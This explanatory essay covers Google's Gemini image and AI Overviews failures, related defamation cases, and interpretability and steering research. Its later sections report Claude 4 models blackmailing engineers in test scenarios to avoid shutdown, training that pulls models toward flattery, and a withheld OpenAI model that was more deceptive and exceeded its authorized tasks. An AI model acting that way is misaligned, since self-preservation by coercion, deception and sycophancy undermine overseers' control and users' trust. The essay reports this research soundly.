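The best-known measurement comes from Oumi, an AI startup that tested Overviews at the request of the *Times*. It ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI compiled. The answers were 85 percent accurate in October 2025, when Overviews used Google's Gemini 2 model, and 91 percent accurate in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3. When Google tested Gemini 3 without search, the model was wrong 28 percent of the time. If the two tests are comparable, retrieval prevents far more errors than it causes, even though it led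 to the glue answer.

The answers also became harder to check. In October, the linked pages failed to fully support 37 percent of the correct answers, and by February this had risen to 56 percent. Combined with the accuracy rates, these figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 percent to 40 percent. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the cited pages didn't support 11 percent of claims, but this rate is for single claims rather than whole answers. If errors were independent, an answer with seven claims would contain at least one unsupported claim about 56 percent of the time.

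Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second objection has some merit, because OpenAI chose questions that were difficult for its own models. The *Times* also went too far in concluding that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That figure assumes that an Overview appears on all 5 trillion searches a year. If Overviews appear on 13.7 percent of them, the same error rate still gives about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

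Data voids are also still a problem. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post claiming he had won an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs. A Google spokesperson said most such examples were "unrealistic searches", much as the company had said in 2024. It is more worrying when people do search for a topic and the available pages are bad. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026), Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam give the example of someone who overhears talk of "15-minute cities" on a bus and looks it up.

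The hosts' older worry was about publishers. Newton thought Google had put the web into "managed decline" by answering questions itself, while Roose replied that paywalls and low-quality pages had been weakening it for years. Oumi cites a study in which visits to media sites fell by more than half between early 2024 and early 2026, though Overviews may not be the only cause. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media, which had sued Google over lost traffic. The judge accepted that the feature may hurt websites but found no breach of antitrust law, according to MobileSyrup's *Judge dismisses antitrust lawsuits over Google AI Overviews* (2026).

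### Harm and liability

Roose predicted that "maybe in the next year or two" someone would rely on an Overview and get hurt. The closest thing to confirmation is an investigation by *The Guardian*, after which Google removed some health summaries in January 2026. *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds "dangerous" flaws* (Edwards, 2026) describes answers about liver blood tests that could lead seriously ill people to think they were healthy, and a critical error about pancreatic cancer. *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes patients at risk but doesn't identify one who was harmed. Such a case would be hard to find because patients who skip a follow-up appointment seldom leave a record of why.

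Thousands of worried people might search "What is the normal range for liver blood tests", so Google could hardly call the query uncommon. Google responded by disabling Overviews for specific searches, although Reid had written in 2024 that the company doesn't simply fix queries one by one.

The clearest claims of injury come from the people and businesses that AI Overviews described. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the company's sales staff had noticed canceled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had seen on Google that the company had settled with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued the company. According to the complaint, none of the pages Google cited contained the claim.

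Roose had said on the show that he'd heard arguments that Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, wouldn't cover Overviews because Google itself writes them. It also matters whether an Overview faithfully summarizes a source or invents a claim, because Google could at least point to a Reddit user as the author of the glue advice. If Wolf River is right about the cited pages, Google can't attribute the statements in that case to another author.

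American courts have let some of these cases go forward. In July 2026 a Delaware court refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who, according to Claims Journal (2026), accuses Google of spreading "radioactive lies" that portray him as a rapist. In September a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of a suit to proceed by James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that Overviews said he was serving a life sentence, once adding "according to Wikipedia", though the Wikipedia article did not say this. He also alleges that false claims continued to appear into late September 2026, long after he had complained. These rulings only allow the cases to continue, so Roose's question is still open in the United States.

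In 2026, a Munich court went further and held Google liable under German law for Overviews that linked companies to an alleged fraud scheme. PPC Land reports that the court found the answers contained claims missing from the sources and had a structure that Google's system had created itself. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judges rejected this because they considered the Overview "a self-contained statement" that gave readers no sign it might be unreliable. Google has said it will appeal.

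## Haste or weak control: testing the two explanations

Gemini produced an image of an Asian woman in a German uniform because of a hidden instruction, and AI Overviews presented a Reddit joke about glue as cooking advice because of a search ranking. Two broader explanations could cover both failures. The first is haste, meaning that Google released the products before its staff had checked them properly. The second is weak control, meaning that the methods for steering language models are so imprecise that any company would have had similar failures.

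Neither host presented haste and weak control as competing explanations, though Newton came closest to arguing for haste. In a separate segment of the 31 May episode, both hosts talked about how little anyone understands these models, but they didn't apply the point to Google. They also didn't call either failure an alignment problem. Both failures fit the plain meaning of the term, since neither product did what its makers and users intended, but that link is a reader's inference.

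### How much Google had tested

On the show, Newton described a series of launches that went from bad to worse, ending with AI Overviews, which he joked were "going to kill your family". Several bad launches in a row suggest a problem with how a company launches products, but they don't show what the problem is. Newton didn't say that Google had skipped any checks.

Dave Willner, OpenAI's former head of trust and safety, told Platformer in February that fixing the pictures would take a lot of work, which Google's staff "probably weren't given resources to do correctly in the time available". Willner knew this kind of work well, but he was guessing about Google. He also thought the problem itself was hard, because a system would need much more nuance to depict both history and a present in which not every CEO is a white man.

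Google had tested Gemini's models for bias and toxicity, and in December 2023 it held back the largest one for further safety checks, so it still cared about safety. But an image of a racially mixed group of Vikings would pass a test for stereotypes. More time would have helped only if testers had used it to look for overcorrection.

Haste explains AI Overviews less well. Roose reminded listeners that Google had tested the feature as Search Generative Experience. Volunteers had used that version since May 2023, a year before the launch. Reid wrote that Google had also asked people to try to break the feature, evaluated it on samples of typical queries, and run it on a share of real search traffic.

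Tests like these can still miss rare errors. Suppose one query in 100,000 produces a dangerous answer. A sample of 10,000 queries then has about a 90 percent chance of containing none, but if Google shows 100 million Overviews in a day, about 1,000 of them will be dangerous. These numbers are invented, but search operates at roughly this scale. Google did move quickly from limited tests to the whole United States. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people to each mistake, though it might not have revealed the mistakes any sooner.

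### Why a correction spreads, and a patch doesn't

A company can steer a model with a written instruction or with more training, and either can affect cases the company didn't anticipate. Roose's favorite Gemini picture showed Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, as Asian men. An instruction to vary people's ethnicity applies to specific, named people as well as to generic figures such as a doctor, unless somebody writes an exception.

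The effects of training spread for a different reason. The same internal numbers help produce all of a model's answers, so changing them to correct one answer can alter others. Gemini's refusals to draw white people may have come about this way, though Google hasn't confirmed it. In a toy example with invented numbers, a model gives each request a refusal score, where −3 means a 5 percent chance of refusal, 0 means 50 percent and 3 means 95 percent. Ordinary requests score −3.

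1. Developers train the model to refuse hateful requests. In their examples, every hateful request uses hostile language and also specifies white people.
2. Training has to add 6 points to move these requests from −3 to 3. Nothing in the examples shows which of the two traits matters, so each gets 3 points.
3. "A white veterinarian with a dog" contains no hostile language but gains 3 points for "white". It scores 0, and the model refuses it half the time. "A Black veterinarian with a dog" stays at −3.
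4. After complaints, the company adds a rule that always allows the white veterinarian. "A white teacher" still scores 0.

The proper fix is to also train on harmless requests for white people, so that all 6 points shift to hostile language. That requires working out what the wrongly refused requests have in common.

Newton described Google's response to the bad Overviews as "whack-a-mole", with the company stepping in whenever a screenshot came close to going viral. Such patches make sense in an emergency, and Google also made some broader changes. But once a company has patched the famous queries, nobody can use them to test whether the underlying fault remains.

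Weak control can't be the whole explanation if Roose was right that rival AI search products did better, since their makers used the same kind of technology.

### Josh Batson and the Golden Gate Bridge

Interpretability research aims to let developers look inside a model and see, for example, that it has tied "white" to "hateful", so that they don't have to work this out from complaints. Introducing the subject on 31 May, Newton recalled that he and Roose had been asking for some time how anyone could make these systems safe without understanding them. Their guest, Josh Batson, had co-written a new paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models.

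Batson told the New York Times hosts to imagine opening a black box and finding thousands of flashing green lights. The lights are the model's neurons, each a number that rises and falls as the model processes text. Researchers had once hoped that each neuron would stand for one idea, but that turned out to be wrong. Batson compared asking what a single neuron means to asking what the letter C means in English.

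Dictionary learning looks for the words instead, meaning patterns of lights that come on together. If *x* is the list of neuron values at one moment, the method looks for fixed patterns *d₁*, *d₂* and so on, and strengths *f₁*, *f₂* and so on, such that

*x* ≈ *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + *f₃d₃* + …

with nearly all of the strengths at zero. A handful of patterns, which researchers call features, then describes what the model is processing at that moment. Anthropic had first tried this on a small model and found simple features, such as one for answers in French and another for web addresses. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the team had to record hundreds of millions or even billions of internal states. The method finds patterns without labeling them, so the researchers then searched through text to see what switched each one on.

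They found about 10 million features. Some stood for individual scientists, such as Rosalind Franklin. Others were more abstract, such as one for inner conflict, which was close to features for romantic breakups and political tensions.

The best-known feature activated for the Golden Gate Bridge's name in several languages, for a photo of the bridge, and for a description of crossing the water from San Francisco to Marin. That showed only a correlation, so the researchers turned the feature up and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Batson compared this to stimulating a nerve and watching the arm move, which is good evidence that the nerve controls the arm.

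Anthropic let the public try this version for a day or two. Asked for a spaghetti recipe, it listed the bridge among the ingredients, "for incredible views". It also placed the Rwandan genocide in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1937, then added that this was incorrect. The hosts enjoyed these answers and didn't connect them with Google, but the bridge in the recipe resembles Gemini's images of Google's founders as Asian. In both cases one adjustment applied to every request, including those where it made no sense. Dictionary learning let Anthropic choose much more precisely what to change, but it didn't determine which requests the change should apply to.

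Batson thought monitoring was one of the easiest uses of features. A feature for scam emails would be active whenever Claude was writing one, even if a user had tricked it into doing so. He was also interested in a flattery feature, which made Claude congratulate a user on inventing the phrase "stop and smell the roses" when it was turned up. Training from human feedback pulls models toward flattery because people tend to rate it highly, so this is another case of a training signal having effects its designers didn't want. Monitoring might have helped with the glue answer if the model had a reliable feature for jokes, but the bad advice was already in the page Google had retrieved.

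Roose raised the main limitation, which was cost. Chris Olah, who led the research, had told him that Claude might contain hundreds of millions or billions of features, and that finding them all would cost far more than building the model. Batson agreed that scaling up the existing method would be too expensive. He hoped for better methods, and thought researchers might need to map only the areas that worried them.

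### Steering models since 2024

Anthropic has since published a detailed test of what targeted corrections achieve. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. They traced the behavior largely to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of chat and didn't carry over to situations in which the model used tools and acted by itself. Gemini's correction had the opposite problem of applying too broadly.

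The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios resembling the test. The researchers compared several versions, measuring length in tokens, or pieces of words:

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehavior in the tests |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of examples that resist a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples that also give ethical reasons | about 3% |
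| About 85 million tokens of examples with reasons | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as the best version of the direct approach and used one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the advice looked much less like the test. The model trained on it also scored better on a broader assessment of misbehavior. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude revised each answer against its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate went back up to 19 percent.

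Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of patching. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can fix a symptom while making the test less useful for detecting the underlying problem. The experiments used artificial scenarios and one company's models, so they provide little direct evidence about image prompts or search. But some methods worked much better than others, which counts against the strongest form of the weak-control explanation, that nobody could get this right.

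Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but he remained very worried about future ones.

Interpretability has been useful but incomplete. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had turned from trying to understand models fully toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The team did this partly out of urgency, since newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. To monitor models, Anthropic now uses tools that translate their internal activity into text, but it doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defense. Lindsey also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

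In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith reported that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward practical problems. Dictionary learning is still in use, and in June 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* described the main tool for it as valuable. But the answer to Newton's question has changed since Batson's visit. Companies are now trying to make models safe enough without first understanding them completely.

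### Do companies hold back?

The last segment of the 31 May episode dealt with caution, mostly at OpenAI. The company had given Newton early access to its new voice assistant, but withdrew his access after he had used it for about 40 minutes. OpenAI told him this was for "safety reasons", without saying what they were.

The hosts also discussed Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had just said that the company launched ChatGPT without telling the board. Newton thought an ordinary startup's directors would have been delighted by such a success, but OpenAI had been set up to manage its releases carefully. If Toner's account is right, the launch that caused Google's "code red" bypassed board oversight, which suggests that haste was a problem in the wider AI race as well as at Google.

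Asked whether he felt safer than a year earlier, Newton answered "yes and no". He said governments had begun to take AI safety seriously, but OpenAI, after promising to move cautiously, was "racing at 100 miles an hour". Earlier in the episode, he had said Google was working on AI search at the same speed. Roose was a little more optimistic, because governments had moved faster than he expected. He mentioned Google DeepMind's new Frontier Safety Framework and the voluntary pledges that 16 AI companies had made in Seoul. Google's framework wouldn't have stopped the launch of AI Overviews, which recommended glue, because it concerns severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks.

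A clearer case of restraint came in September 2026, when OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

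The decision shows that a leading company can stop a launch because of test results, even in a close race. But the pause was short, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision also depended on tests that measured the right thing, and Google's checks on Gemini in 2023 apparently did not.

### The hosts' later interviews with Google

Roose and Newton returned to Google's headquarters in May 2025. In Hard Fork's *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025), they described a company with far more "swagger and confidence" about AI than in the previous two years. They also joked that AI Overviews would explain the made-up saying "you can't lick a badger twice".

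Hassabis told the Hard Fork hosts that a truly general AI would have to be so consistent that even top experts struggled to find "trivial flaws" in it. He said an average person could easily find them in current systems. He was speaking about AI broadly, but it was a frank remark from the head of Google's AI division a year after the glue answer.

Google's AlphaEvolve system searches for better computer programs by generating many ideas, some of them wild, and testing which ones work. Hassabis said that "hallucination" could be another word for imagination in this setting. An invented answer is harmless there because a separate test rejects it, whereas AI Overviews put the model's answer straight in front of the user.

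A year later, Hard Fork's interview *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026) began with a mention of Bard. The hosts didn't ask Pichai about Gemini's pictures or the glue, but they did ask about complaints over Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model Google had released the day before. Pichai said there could be "some regressions", which Google would quickly address with further training.

He sounded more careful about search and agents. He said changes to search would continue to be "methodical", and Google would win people's trust in agents step by step, as it had with self-driving cars. Companies approaching AI that improves itself, he said, would need to consult widely and "avoid race conditions". But he also said 30 to 60 days in this field now look like five years, and he wanted government checks that didn't slow companies down too much.
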